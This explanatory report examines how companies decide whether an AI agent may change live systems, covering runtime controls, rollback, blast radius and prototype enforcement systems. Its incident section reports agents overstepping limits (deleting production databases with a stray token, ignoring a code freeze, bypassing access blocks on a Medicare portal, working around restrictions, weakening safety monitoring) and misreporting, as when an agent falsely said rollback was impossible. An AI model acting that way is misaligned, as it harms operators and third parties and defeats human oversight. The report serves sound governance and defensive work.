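# Deciding whether an AI agent may change live enterprise systems: runtime controls, rollback and blast radius

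## What is decided when an AI agent is let into a company's live systems?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses steps towards a goal and acts through tools. Companies increasingly let agents work in the systems that handle their payments, customer records, code and infrastructure. A mistake there can move money out of an account or stop a website working, so someone in the company has to decide whether a given use of an agent is acceptable, before it starts and again while it runs. An admissibility test is a pass/fail check of whether that use is acceptable. It covers what the surrounding software can enforce, record and undo while the agent works, and how much damage a wrong change would do if it got through.

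### Agents, tool calls and enterprise state

An AI agent works in a loop, planning a step, taking it, checking the result and revising the plan, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of filing receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and submits the claim to the company's expense system. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, a case nobody scripted, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then try again using what it finds.

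The model never acts on the expense system directly. It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for instance "schedule payment" with a supplier, an amount and a date. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a sequence in which the developer lists the available tools, the model returns a request, other software carries out the operation, and the result goes back to the model. Before the operation runs, ordinary software can let the request through, hold it for a person or block it. The place where it does so is called an enforcement point, and a runtime control is any limit that software outside the model applies while the agent is working. Whoever runs the tool controls this step, though. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer's software usually receives those calls only once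 they are complete.

Enterprise state means the live records, settings and commitments that an organisation's systems hold and act on. Examples include a supplier's bank account number, a firewall rule and a signed contract. Write access is permission to change enterprise state.

When an AI agent writes something wrong to a live system, the error goes straight to other systems, which use it as if it were correct, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer normally has to get past a reader before it does any harm. *World of Workflows*, a benchmark from January 2026, used a test environment with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, built on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run internal processes. Changing one record could set off changes in others that the agent could not see. The models of the time consistently failed to predict these side effects and broke constraints without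 detecting it. Newer models may predict the side effects better, but their edits will still trigger the rules that cause them.

Some writes are also hard to correct. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), described an agent that took another customer off a waiting list to fulfil its user's request. The user had not approved that step, and the agent could not reverse it. Reading is risky too, because nobody can reliably take back a disclosure. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that only summarises customer cases and drafts replies, where requiring approval before it sends anything does not undo its reading of sensitive files.

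Tools that change things now account for most agent tool use. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public agent tools by whether they read data, analyse it or modify something outside the agent. Modifying tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, so the figures show what developers install rather than how often agents call each tool.

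Most of this activity seems to be fairly harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. Of these, 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, though Claude itself made those classifications. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering and a few per cent at most from finance, so these overall figures are weak evidence about an agent that pays suppliers.

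### An invented example: the accounts-payable agent

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to run its accounts payable, the office that pays suppliers. The agent reads invoices, edits supplier records and schedules payments. Each day it handles 400 invoices, averaging €2,500, and makes 8 edits to supplier records. The payment system sends all scheduled payments in one daily payment run at 16:00, which carries €1 million on an average day.

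If each invoice leads to one scheduled payment, the agent makes 408 writes a day. Supplier edits are about 2% of them but deserve far more than 2% of the attention. A wrong amount on one invoice affects one payment, while a wrong bank account number in a supplier record misdirects every later payment to that supplier, however accurately the agent reads the invoices. Timing also matters, because an accountant can cancel a scheduled payment with a few clicks at 15:00, but by 17:00 the money has left and the company has to ask for it back.

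This is a deliberately awkward case. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Helping to handle a million euros a day is hard to describe that way, so the company needs good reasons to go ahead.

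### What passes or fails

The company approves or rejects a scenario, which is one agent with its task, tools, permissions and target systems. It cannot usefully judge whether the agent is safe in general. For example, an agent that schedules payments to existing suppliers is one scenario. If the company also gives that agent permission to change the suppliers' bank details, that is a different scenario and needs a separate decision.

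A single decision covering everything an agent might do is too coarse, as the example of Dayos, an enterprise automation company, shows. Dayos replaced its internal IT ticketing system with an agent. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of ticket on how severe a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed and how feasible it was for a human to review the work. According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agent fully handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and an engineer has to approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes.

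The first half of the admissibility test is whether controls, evidence and rollback work at runtime. In the accounts-payable scenario, the examiners would check that the payment system blocks a payment over the limit, whatever the model requests. They would look for an evidence record, which is stored data linking each action to its authority, the decision on it and its effect, so that an auditor can trace a payment back to an invoice and an approval. They would test rollback by changing a supplier record and then restoring its previous state. Where restoration is impossible, as with money already sent, they would ask what compensating action is available, such as a refund from the supplier.

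The second half of the decision is about how far a wrong change would spread if it got through. Suppose a bad account number reaches the payment run at 16:00. The ledger then shows the invoice as paid, the cash forecast relies on the ledger, and the real supplier, still unpaid, may stop delivering. Examiners trace these links with a dependency graph, a map of which processes, data, applications and teams rely on which others. They use it to work out the blast radius, which is the harm an agent can still cause, directly and through dependent systems, once controls are enforced. OpenAI pairs the blast radius with the reachable surface, which is everything the agent can read, change or send to, and the maximum completed effect, which is the worst the agent can finish before someone or something else has to decide again.

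A company needs both rollback and a sound estimate of the blast radius. Even if it can restore a supplier record perfectly, other applications may already have copied the wrong number. A low estimate of the blast radius is unreliable if it assumes a payment limit that nobody has enforced. Some trade-off between the two is possible. Dayos accepts after-the-fact audits for password resets because a mistake does little damage and is easy to reverse. The same arrangement would be hard to defend for bank details.

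### Ability, access and assessment

Companies already ask several questions like this one about software, but the answers to those questions don't replace the test.

A capability evaluation tests whether the agent can do the task. The company needs to know that, but a high score doesn't show whether anything would catch the agent's mistakes. An agent that handles 99% of invoices correctly will still get about four a day wrong, worth some €10,000 at the average value. Capability figures can also overstate reliability if they count a task as passed when any of several attempts succeeds, because an accounts-payable agent gets only one try at each payment. An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in five tries, but it will succeed all five times only 59% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found a similar gap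 in its experiments between what models could do and what they did consistently, and reliability improved more slowly than accuracy.

Some release procedures nevertheless rest on a success rate. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes approving an agent that passes at least 95% of its simulations, sending one that passes 80% to 95% to a human reviewer, and rejecting the rest. A gate in the infrastructure blocks deployment of a rejected agent. But if a 5% failure rate carried over to live work, the invented company would mishandle 20 invoices a day, worth €50,000 in total. A single pass rate also gives a misread invoice date the same weight as a wrong bank account. Simulation results should therefore count as evidence in the admissibility test but not decide it alone.

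An access grant determines only whether the agent may log in and which functions it may call. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it, because invoice processing depends on it. The agent may have every technical permission it needs, with the vendor on the approved list and the amount within the limit. But renewal means signing a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. An employee would recognise a new commitment and escalate it, and conventional software would stop because its rules did not cover the case, but the agent may well go ahead.

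An admissibility verdict has to lapse or reopen when the scenario changes, unlike a one-off risk assessment, which a team completes before launch and files away. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners show how a one-off assessment can fail in a hypothetical case close to the accounts-payable one. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at initial deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, modifies contracts and approves payments. The attack triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The original assessment may have been accurate when the team wrote it. OpenAI lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments among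 the changes that should prompt a review.

A risk assessment typically ends with managers judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable, which is how IMDA frames the last step. The admissibility test includes that judgement, but someone must first show the controls working.

### Scenarios before deployment, actions at each step

Some actions within a scenario may be unacceptable even after the scenario has passed. A single action is admissible if the rules permit it in the state the system is in when the action takes effect. Suppose the accounts-payable scenario passed last month. At 10:00 today the agent schedules a €2,500 payment to a supplier, within every limit. At 15:00 the purchasing department blocks that supplier over a dispute. By 16:00 the payment is no longer admissible, although the scenario still is and the agent's request was within the rules when made. *Atomic Decision Boundaries*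 (Fernandez, 2026) formally ties admissibility to the state at the moment of change.

Some researchers would rely mostly on this second level. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent requesting permission to release new code to customers. The release needs separate signed statements from the automated test system, the code-review system and the security scanner. Each statement applies only to that request and expires, and a central service verifies the signatures before it applies the policy. The invented company could treat bank-detail changes the same way, requiring one signed confirmation from the supplier and another from a member of the finance team.

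Even if checks on single actions were good enough, the company would still need a verdict on the scenario. Someone has to choose which actions need confirmation, make sure that the agent has no other route to the same record, and consider what happens when both confirmations are genuine and the change is still wrong. The verdict also depends on the checks, because no examination before launch can foresee every supplier dispute. A large part of reaching the verdict is therefore establishing that the scenario can refuse an inadmissible action when one comes up.

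### Where the practice comes from

No standard bears the name "admissibility test". The practice is an assembly of parts from change control, security engineering and recent guidance on agents.

Change control is the oldest of these. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a widely used catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Its control on configuration changes, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*, requires an organisation to decide which types of change need control, review each proposal, approve or reject it, and keep records. A companion control, available in Open Security Architecture's *CM-04 Impact Analyses*, requires an analysis of the potential security and privacy impacts before anyone makes the change. Together, the two controls loosely resemble the two halves of the admissibility test.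 However, they cover changes to a system's configuration, whereas paying an invoice is everyday business inside the system, and a review board that meets weekly cannot check 408 writes a day.

Some security engineering practices apply to agents, such as granting the least privilege a task needs and never relying on a single safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. They also acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature and that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work for agents.

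The newer guidance, including the documents from IMDA and OpenAI, adds material specific to agents, especially on autonomy and unscripted actions. It has not yet produced a common examination, so two companies can both announce that an agent passed after examining quite different things. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) surveys the neighbouring fields, from agent evaluation to regulatory compliance, and concludes that none of them alone is enough to decide whether an agent should go into production.

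## What has gone wrong when agents could act on live systems?

Agents have deleted live databases and written files to a government server that nobody had asked them to touch. Each published account of such an incident shows examiners a way controls can fail, and a company can check whether its own scenario could fail the same way. For each incident, it helps to ask whether software enforced a limit on the agent, whether people could tell from the evidence what had happened, whether rollback worked, and whether anything contained the damage.

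### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. The agent came from the programming tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened.

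The agent's login details did not match what the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. For that it needed an API token, which works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation, deleting the live database in nine seconds.

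When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Agents' accounts of their own actions are unreliable, but Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, which would make such a mistake easy. Crane was at his computer and realized within moments that something was wrong when he started getting texts about systems going down.

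Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while their customers were arriving to collect cars. Some newer clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

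Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday, 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane. Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. It took about two days to find out that recovery was possible, a delay that an examiner who asked only whether a backup existed would have missed.

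The two companies disagree about whether customers could restrict Railway's tokens. Crane writes that they could not. Abdelwahab replies that they could limit a token to a single project and environment, but concedes that the setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Either way, this token allowed far more than its job required. A project token, as Abdelwahab describes it, would have limited which project and environment the agent could change, but not what it could do there. If PocketOS had made one for managing domains in production, the agent might still have used it to delete the production database.

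Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails against destructive commands. He cites a December 2025 case in which the agent acknowledged a user's instruction, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment on the PocketOS deletion, but Leib's report includes no reply from either.

PocketOS's safety rules were written instructions telling the model not to run destructive commands unless a user asked for them, and nothing outside the model enforced them. A newer model might not have made the same guess, but the token would still have worked. Railway's main fix does not depend on the model. Deletions requested through its API now take effect after 48 hours and can be undone until then, as was already the case for dashboard deletions.

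### Replit, July 2025

Nine months earlier, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service that lets people program by describing what they want. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database. According to SaaStr, the database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as an instruction to the model, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one at the time. The agent still had write access to live data because Replit used a single database for preview, testing and production, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains.

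SaaStr's account does not state how long the deletion went unnoticed. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him that rollback would not work. This was false. Replit's own documentation described the feature, according to The Stack, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. He could easily have given up on data that was still there. The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. According to heise online, the app was a demo, though it contained real data, and the loss was about 100 hours of work.

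Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones. He also promised a planning-only mode that would let the agent discuss changes without making them, though SaaStr doubts that this would enforce a freeze. Separating the databases looks like the stronger fix because it removes the agent's direct route to live data, but it isn't sufficient. PocketOS already kept staging separate from production, and its agent reached production with a token that worked in both.

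### Agents in other organisations' systems

The agents at PocketOS and Replit damaged systems that their users had chosen to connect them to. In 2026 several AI companies also disclosed that their agents had acted on systems belonging to someone else.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The agent could do this without permission because it could reach the portal over the internet and the blocks did not hold. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the incident had potentially compromised three other government systems.

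The known harm is limited. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient or client records.

The delay in notification is harder to excuse. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September. That was 84 days after the access. OpenAI may have noticed the access earlier, so 84 days is only an upper limit on how long it took to detect it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts to show that there were delays in Canberra as well. Once Services Australia knew about the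 files the agent had written, it could delete them, but it could not undo the agent's reading of other files.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) summarises a disclosure from July about three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' production environments. One went undetected for months.

In October, Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but it took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called unacceptable. Anthropic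 described the overall impact of the unintended actions as minimal. Live internet access had made them possible, and the company suspended it for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI reported in the same month that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions.

Many of these incidents happened during tests of an agent's abilities, some of which deliberately involve hacking, so they are weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would do the same. But they show that listing a scenario's target systems does not confine the agent to them. If the accounts-payable agent can open any web page, it can reach every form on the internet that accepts submissions, even if the scenario doesn't list those sites.

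### The Swedish television edit, October 2026

Another widely reported incident probably did not involve an agent. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a Swedish reality show. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the report, in which unnamed sources said that the production company had given an agent access to the server holding the edited material, and that the agent had erased many hundreds of days' work beyond recovery. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

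The story spread quickly. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the AI claims disputed on the first day. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, put TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup under the headline, then told the AI version in the article. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* also led with the agent and mentioned further down that TV4 blamed "the human factor".

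*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4's investigation found that a person had deleted the show and that no AI was involved. TV4 commissioned the show, so its investigation is not independent, but it is better evidence than anonymous sources. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to 2027.

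It is not publicly known which permission allowed the deletion or how long it took anyone to notice. The failed backup is still a useful warning, because it would have done just as much harm if an agent had deleted the data.

### What incident counts leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved, which appears to be the largest count of agent failures. Cyera sells security products, including one for guarding agents, so it benefits if the problem looks large. The count may still be accurate, but it should be compared with an independent figure.

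No academic or official body appears to publish a separate count of agent incidents. The AI Incident Database lists the Replit deletion as incident 1152, PocketOS as incident 1469 and the Medicare breach as incident 1707, but its numbering covers AI incidents of every kind, including phishing campaigns and a customer-support bot that invented a login policy.

The OECD also runs an incident monitor. Its entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery in the main description. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

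Even a perfect count of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents have write access to live systems or how many changes they make. If 10,000 agents had such access, 188 cases would mean that about 1.9% of them had caused known damage, compared with about 0.02% if a million had it.

A company also needs to know the rate of serious errors in its own kind of work. The hypothetical accounts-payable agent makes about 100,000 writes in a year of 250 working days, so one serious error per 100,000 writes would mean roughly one a year. No public count is close to sufficient to show whether the true rate is higher or lower than that.

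Publicized cases are not a fair sample either. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and Railway's chief executive took up the case personally. Another Railway customer lost a database volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did, and asked for help on the company's forum in *Postgress volume lost* (2026). In the only reply, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. The cause of that deletion is unclear and may not have involved an agent. But anyone who knew only the PocketOS case would overestimate a customer's chances of recovering data.

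PocketOS-style recovery also has limits. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data inside a database asked Railway for the same recovery. The customer learned that the two cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume, not of data inside a database.

The biggest gap in public incident reports is probably errors that go unnoticed at first. A deleted database stops a business within minutes, so somebody notices and may write about it. If an agent enters the wrong bank account number in a supplier record, the company might not find out until the supplier complains about not being paid. Public reports therefore make deletion look like the main danger, though it may well not be for an agent that handles payments. They also cannot show whether agents are more dangerous than employees,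 because nobody has compared them with a similar count of human mistakes.

The table shows which conditions failed in each case, judging by the published accounts. An enforced limit failed in every case that involved an agent, but this is partly a selection effect, because there is usually nothing to report when a limit holds.

| Case | Enforced limit | Evidence | Rollback | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
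| PocketOS | Failed: a token made for web domains could delete live storage | Partly failed: the founder noticed at once, but the interface made backups look unavailable | Failed for about two days, then worked | Failed: a staging task destroyed production data, and rental firms lost their bookings |
| Replit | Failed: the code freeze was only an instruction | Partly failed: the agent gave false information about recovery | Worked, although the agent had ruled it out | Failed: testing and production shared a database |
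| Medicare portal | Failed: the agent got past repeated access blocks | Failed: Services Australia heard from OpenAI after 84 days | Impossible for the files the agent read | Failed: a research task reached an internal government server |
| Anthropic's October report | Failed in most cases: Claude worked around restrictions | Failed in the police case: detection and reporting took two months | Unclear | Failed: actions reached outside websites, with minimal impact according to Anthropic |
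| Swedish television edit (no agent, according to TV4) | Unclear | Unclear: press reports and TV4 disagreed about the cause | Failed for the edit, though the raw footage survived | Partly failed: the premiere moved to 2027 |

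## When does a rule count as an enforced control?

A rule counts as an enforced control only if software outside the model stops actions that break it. The rules that failed at PocketOS and Replit were only instructions to a model. Whether software can stop an action depends largely on where it sits between the agent's request and the system that carries out the request.

### One tool call, from proposal to effect

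Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes a tool call to pay a supplier €2,500. The call is only a proposal at this stage. An enforcement point, typically a gateway between the agent and the company's systems, intercepts it and passes the details to a policy engine, a program that compares requests with rules and returns allow, deny or hold for a person. If the result is allow, the gateway obtains a credential, such as a short-lived access token, and uses it to send the request to the payment system, which schedules the payment.

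The agent never holds the credential in this arrangement, so it can't access the target system directly the way the PocketOS agent did with the token it found.

A call can still go wrong after it is approved. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has permission to take a test server out of service and tries to use it on a production database server. Two tasks might use the same permission at once, or an agent might repeat an operation because the reply to its first attempt got lost. To prevent these errors, a trusted service in KedgeFlow signs a grant for one exact action, target and set of parameters. The gateway compares the request with the grant and marks a single-use allowance as used before it fetches the credential. The allowance stays used even if no reply arrives, so an agent that doesn't know whether a payment went through can't reuse it to pay again.

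In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), the software that runs the tool also checks each request and refuses any without a signed permit. The permit contains a fingerprint computed from the action, so it stops working if anyone changes a detail such as the amount.

Commercial platforms often use coarser controls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes permissions on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds that restrict which tools or services an agent can use. On its own, permission to use a payment tool allows both a €50 payment and a €500,000 one.

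### Four conditions

Every route to the effect has to pass through the control. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and it is probably the hardest condition to meet, because the company first has to find all the routes. He and Yu list direct programming interfaces, remote sessions, administrators' tools, subordinate agents and inherited access tokens. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain that the search is harder for agents than for ordinary software, because an ordinary program's possible calls are fixed in its code, while an agent chooses its calls as it works. One call may also set off effects in other tools and outside services. They want evaluations to examine the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as what the agent did. By that standard, an agent that can reach an administrator's token fails this condition, even if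 it has never used the token.

The control must also hold if the model misreads the rule, forgets it or tries to get around it. The agent must not be able to supply its own approval. KedgeFlow ignores any claim in the agent's request that the action has been approved, and requires approval from an independently authenticated source.

If the control breaks, the action has to wait, which engineers call failing closed. The drawback is that a crashed policy engine also stops legitimate payments. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes a compromise in which sensitive actions wait for every check, while low-stakes actions may go ahead before a slow check finishes, and the system reverses them if the check fails. This only makes sense for actions the company can reverse.

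Finally, the control should run close to the effect. A check on tool calls may not cover everything a tool does once it starts running. Zhou and Zhang point out that controls on browser requests and running processes can catch paths that those checks miss. But a network request may not show which invoice it concerns. The target system usually has the best information. A payment system has the invoice, the supplier, the amount and the pending action, and a check there leaves less time for circumstances to change between the decision and the effect.

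### Instructions and second models

Developers write many rules for agents as text instructions. *ActPlane* (2026) examined 64 popular code repositories with instruction files for agents and found that 64% of the statements in those files were rules about behaviour. The rest described the project.

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) measured what happens when nothing enforces such rules. They used 50 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. The model had a policy document to follow, but the airline's tools would carry out any well-formed request, including a cancellation the policy forbade. GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error, so an operator reading the transcript would have seen nothing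 wrong.

The researchers then added four small programs that checked each proposed change against the policy and the current records before it took effect. Success rose to 42.0%, and a repetition with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test. The programs still blocked at least one change in 43 of the 250 GPT-5.2 runs. Newer models may break fewer rules, but a company can't tell from a clean transcript whether a particular run broke any.

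In the same experiment, one of the four checks produced nearly all of the improvement. It tested whether a booking was eligible for cancellation, and it blocked 161 actions and was right every time. Another check was right only 5% of the time. All four failed open, so if a check crashed, the change went ahead. That is reasonable in an experiment about success rates but a poor choice for payments. In a retail test where the tools already enforced their own rules, the extra checks added little, which supports putting the rule in the target system where possible.

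Having a second model review the agent's actions is a more serious alternative to a prompt, but it is an enforced control only if software blocks the actions that the second model rejects. If the verdict only goes back to the agent as advice, the agent can ignore it like any other instruction. Even with blocking, the second model's decisions are hard to predict.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, takes the blocking approach. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, now checks each tool call by default on individual and team plans. Anthropic keeps an internal log of the kind of behaviour it wants to catch. In the log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of code, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

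Models can be poor judges of whether an action complied with a policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found that every automated evaluator scored between 0.595 and 0.672 for agreement on this question, below the 0.688 that an evaluator would have scored by always answering "compliant". Human annotators agreed with each other only 65% to 74% of the time, so some of the difficulty comes from the policies.

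*NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, and examines 77 disagreements between those checks and a model acting as judge. In 30 of them, the model was wrong about clauses that the checks could test mechanically. But the checks covered only 16 clauses in one set and 11 in another. The model flagged 14 further changes under clauses that nobody had encoded, for example because the reason for a cancellation was unacceptable. A company that drops the judge model may therefore miss some real violations.

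### Sorting the written rules

Some rules shouldn't become runtime controls, and *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) offers a method for deciding which ones should. It first restates a policy as a record with seven parts: who acts, what kind of action it is, which resource it affects, the condition that must hold, the decision to take, the evidence to keep and the person responsible. For example, "Only approved vendors may receive purchase orders" becomes a check that runs whenever the procurement agent creates an order. The vendor must be on the approved list, the software allows or denies the order and signs a record of the decision, and the procurement department is responsible for the rule.

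The next step is to ask whether software could apply the rule in time. A rule is well suited to runtime enforcement if the company must prevent the harm because it would be hard to undo. The software must also be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, apply a precise test without much social or ethical judgement, and leave clear evidence of the result. For rules that do badly on these criteria, the company can instead limit the agent's design, for instance by withholding a tool, or rely on later audits. Koch sends ambiguous, high-impact decisions to a person by default.

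Koch applies the method to an agent that compares quotes and drafts purchase orders:

| Requirement | Fit for runtime enforcement | Where the control goes |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved vendors receive purchase orders | High | A restricted vendor directory, plus a check before each order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need human approval | High | A hold until a person approves |
| The agent reaches only systems it needs for procurement | High to medium | Narrow credentials, plus checks on particular tools and actions |
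| Supplier ranking stays fair, explainable and contestable | Low | The design of the ranking, audits, and human review of exceptions |
| Every change is attributable and replayable | Medium to high | Recording during the work, then storage and review |

No program can look at a proposed ranking and decide whether it is fair. A company could substitute a rule that a program can check, such as "show at least three suppliers", but an agent could follow that rule and still produce an unfair ranking every time. Koch warns against narrowing a policy this way and wants companies to measure whether a control keeps the original policy's meaning.

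Design limits come first because a rule like the vendor rule is much easier to enforce when the agent has only procurement tools and restricted credentials than when it can also send emails and open web pages.

Koch tested none of this in a working system, and the ratings in the case study are one person's judgement. The low agreement between annotators in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* suggests that two teams might sort the same policy differently. That study recommends turning each clause into a test on individual events and separating out the clauses that need interpretation, which at least makes the disagreement visible.

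Rules that pass the sorting can still be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for writing security rules for agents' tools, acknowledges that a missing exception will cause the same wrong decision every time. It recommends having people who did not write the rules invent test scenarios, and deliberately breaking a rule to check whether the tests fail.

Rules can also interact badly, stopping a step that no single rule would stop. In the scheme proposed by *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), each policy gives a proposed step a violation score between 0 and 1, and the software combines the scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, where each π is one policy's score. If five policies each score a step at 0.1, the combined score is about 0.41, so a company that holds everything above 0.4 would stop that step.

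### What prototypes have shown

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested how well a fixed set of rules makes decisions. In this system, deny overrides review and review overrides allow, regardless of the order of the rules. An action that no rule covers goes to a person. An allowed action also needs evidence of the right type, so no number of weak documents can replace a missing change approval.

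The VeriWeave evaluation used 60,000 artificial cases, 2,000 in each of 30 independent runs, with a program supplying the correct answers. VeriWeave decided 98.9% correctly and never allowed an action that it should have held or denied. The researchers then removed one safeguard at a time. Without the evidence requirement, the system wrongly allowed 29% of all cases. The figure was 21% when deny no longer took priority, 13% when unknown actions no longer went to review, and less than 0.1% without the check for contradictory evidence.

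These results show that most of the safeguards have an effect that the others don't duplicate. They are less informative about whether VeriWeave's rules are good, because the answer key used the same ideas about evidence and review as the system.

A smaller test used 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian regulation. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on every one: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it shouldn't have, but it sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to review. Two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same mistakes with equivalent policies, so the mistakes came from the cautious policies rather than the engine. At that rate, the invented company's staff would have to review about 153 of 408 acceptable writes a day. That would take five hours at two minutes each, and people with that much to review start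 approving actions without checking them.

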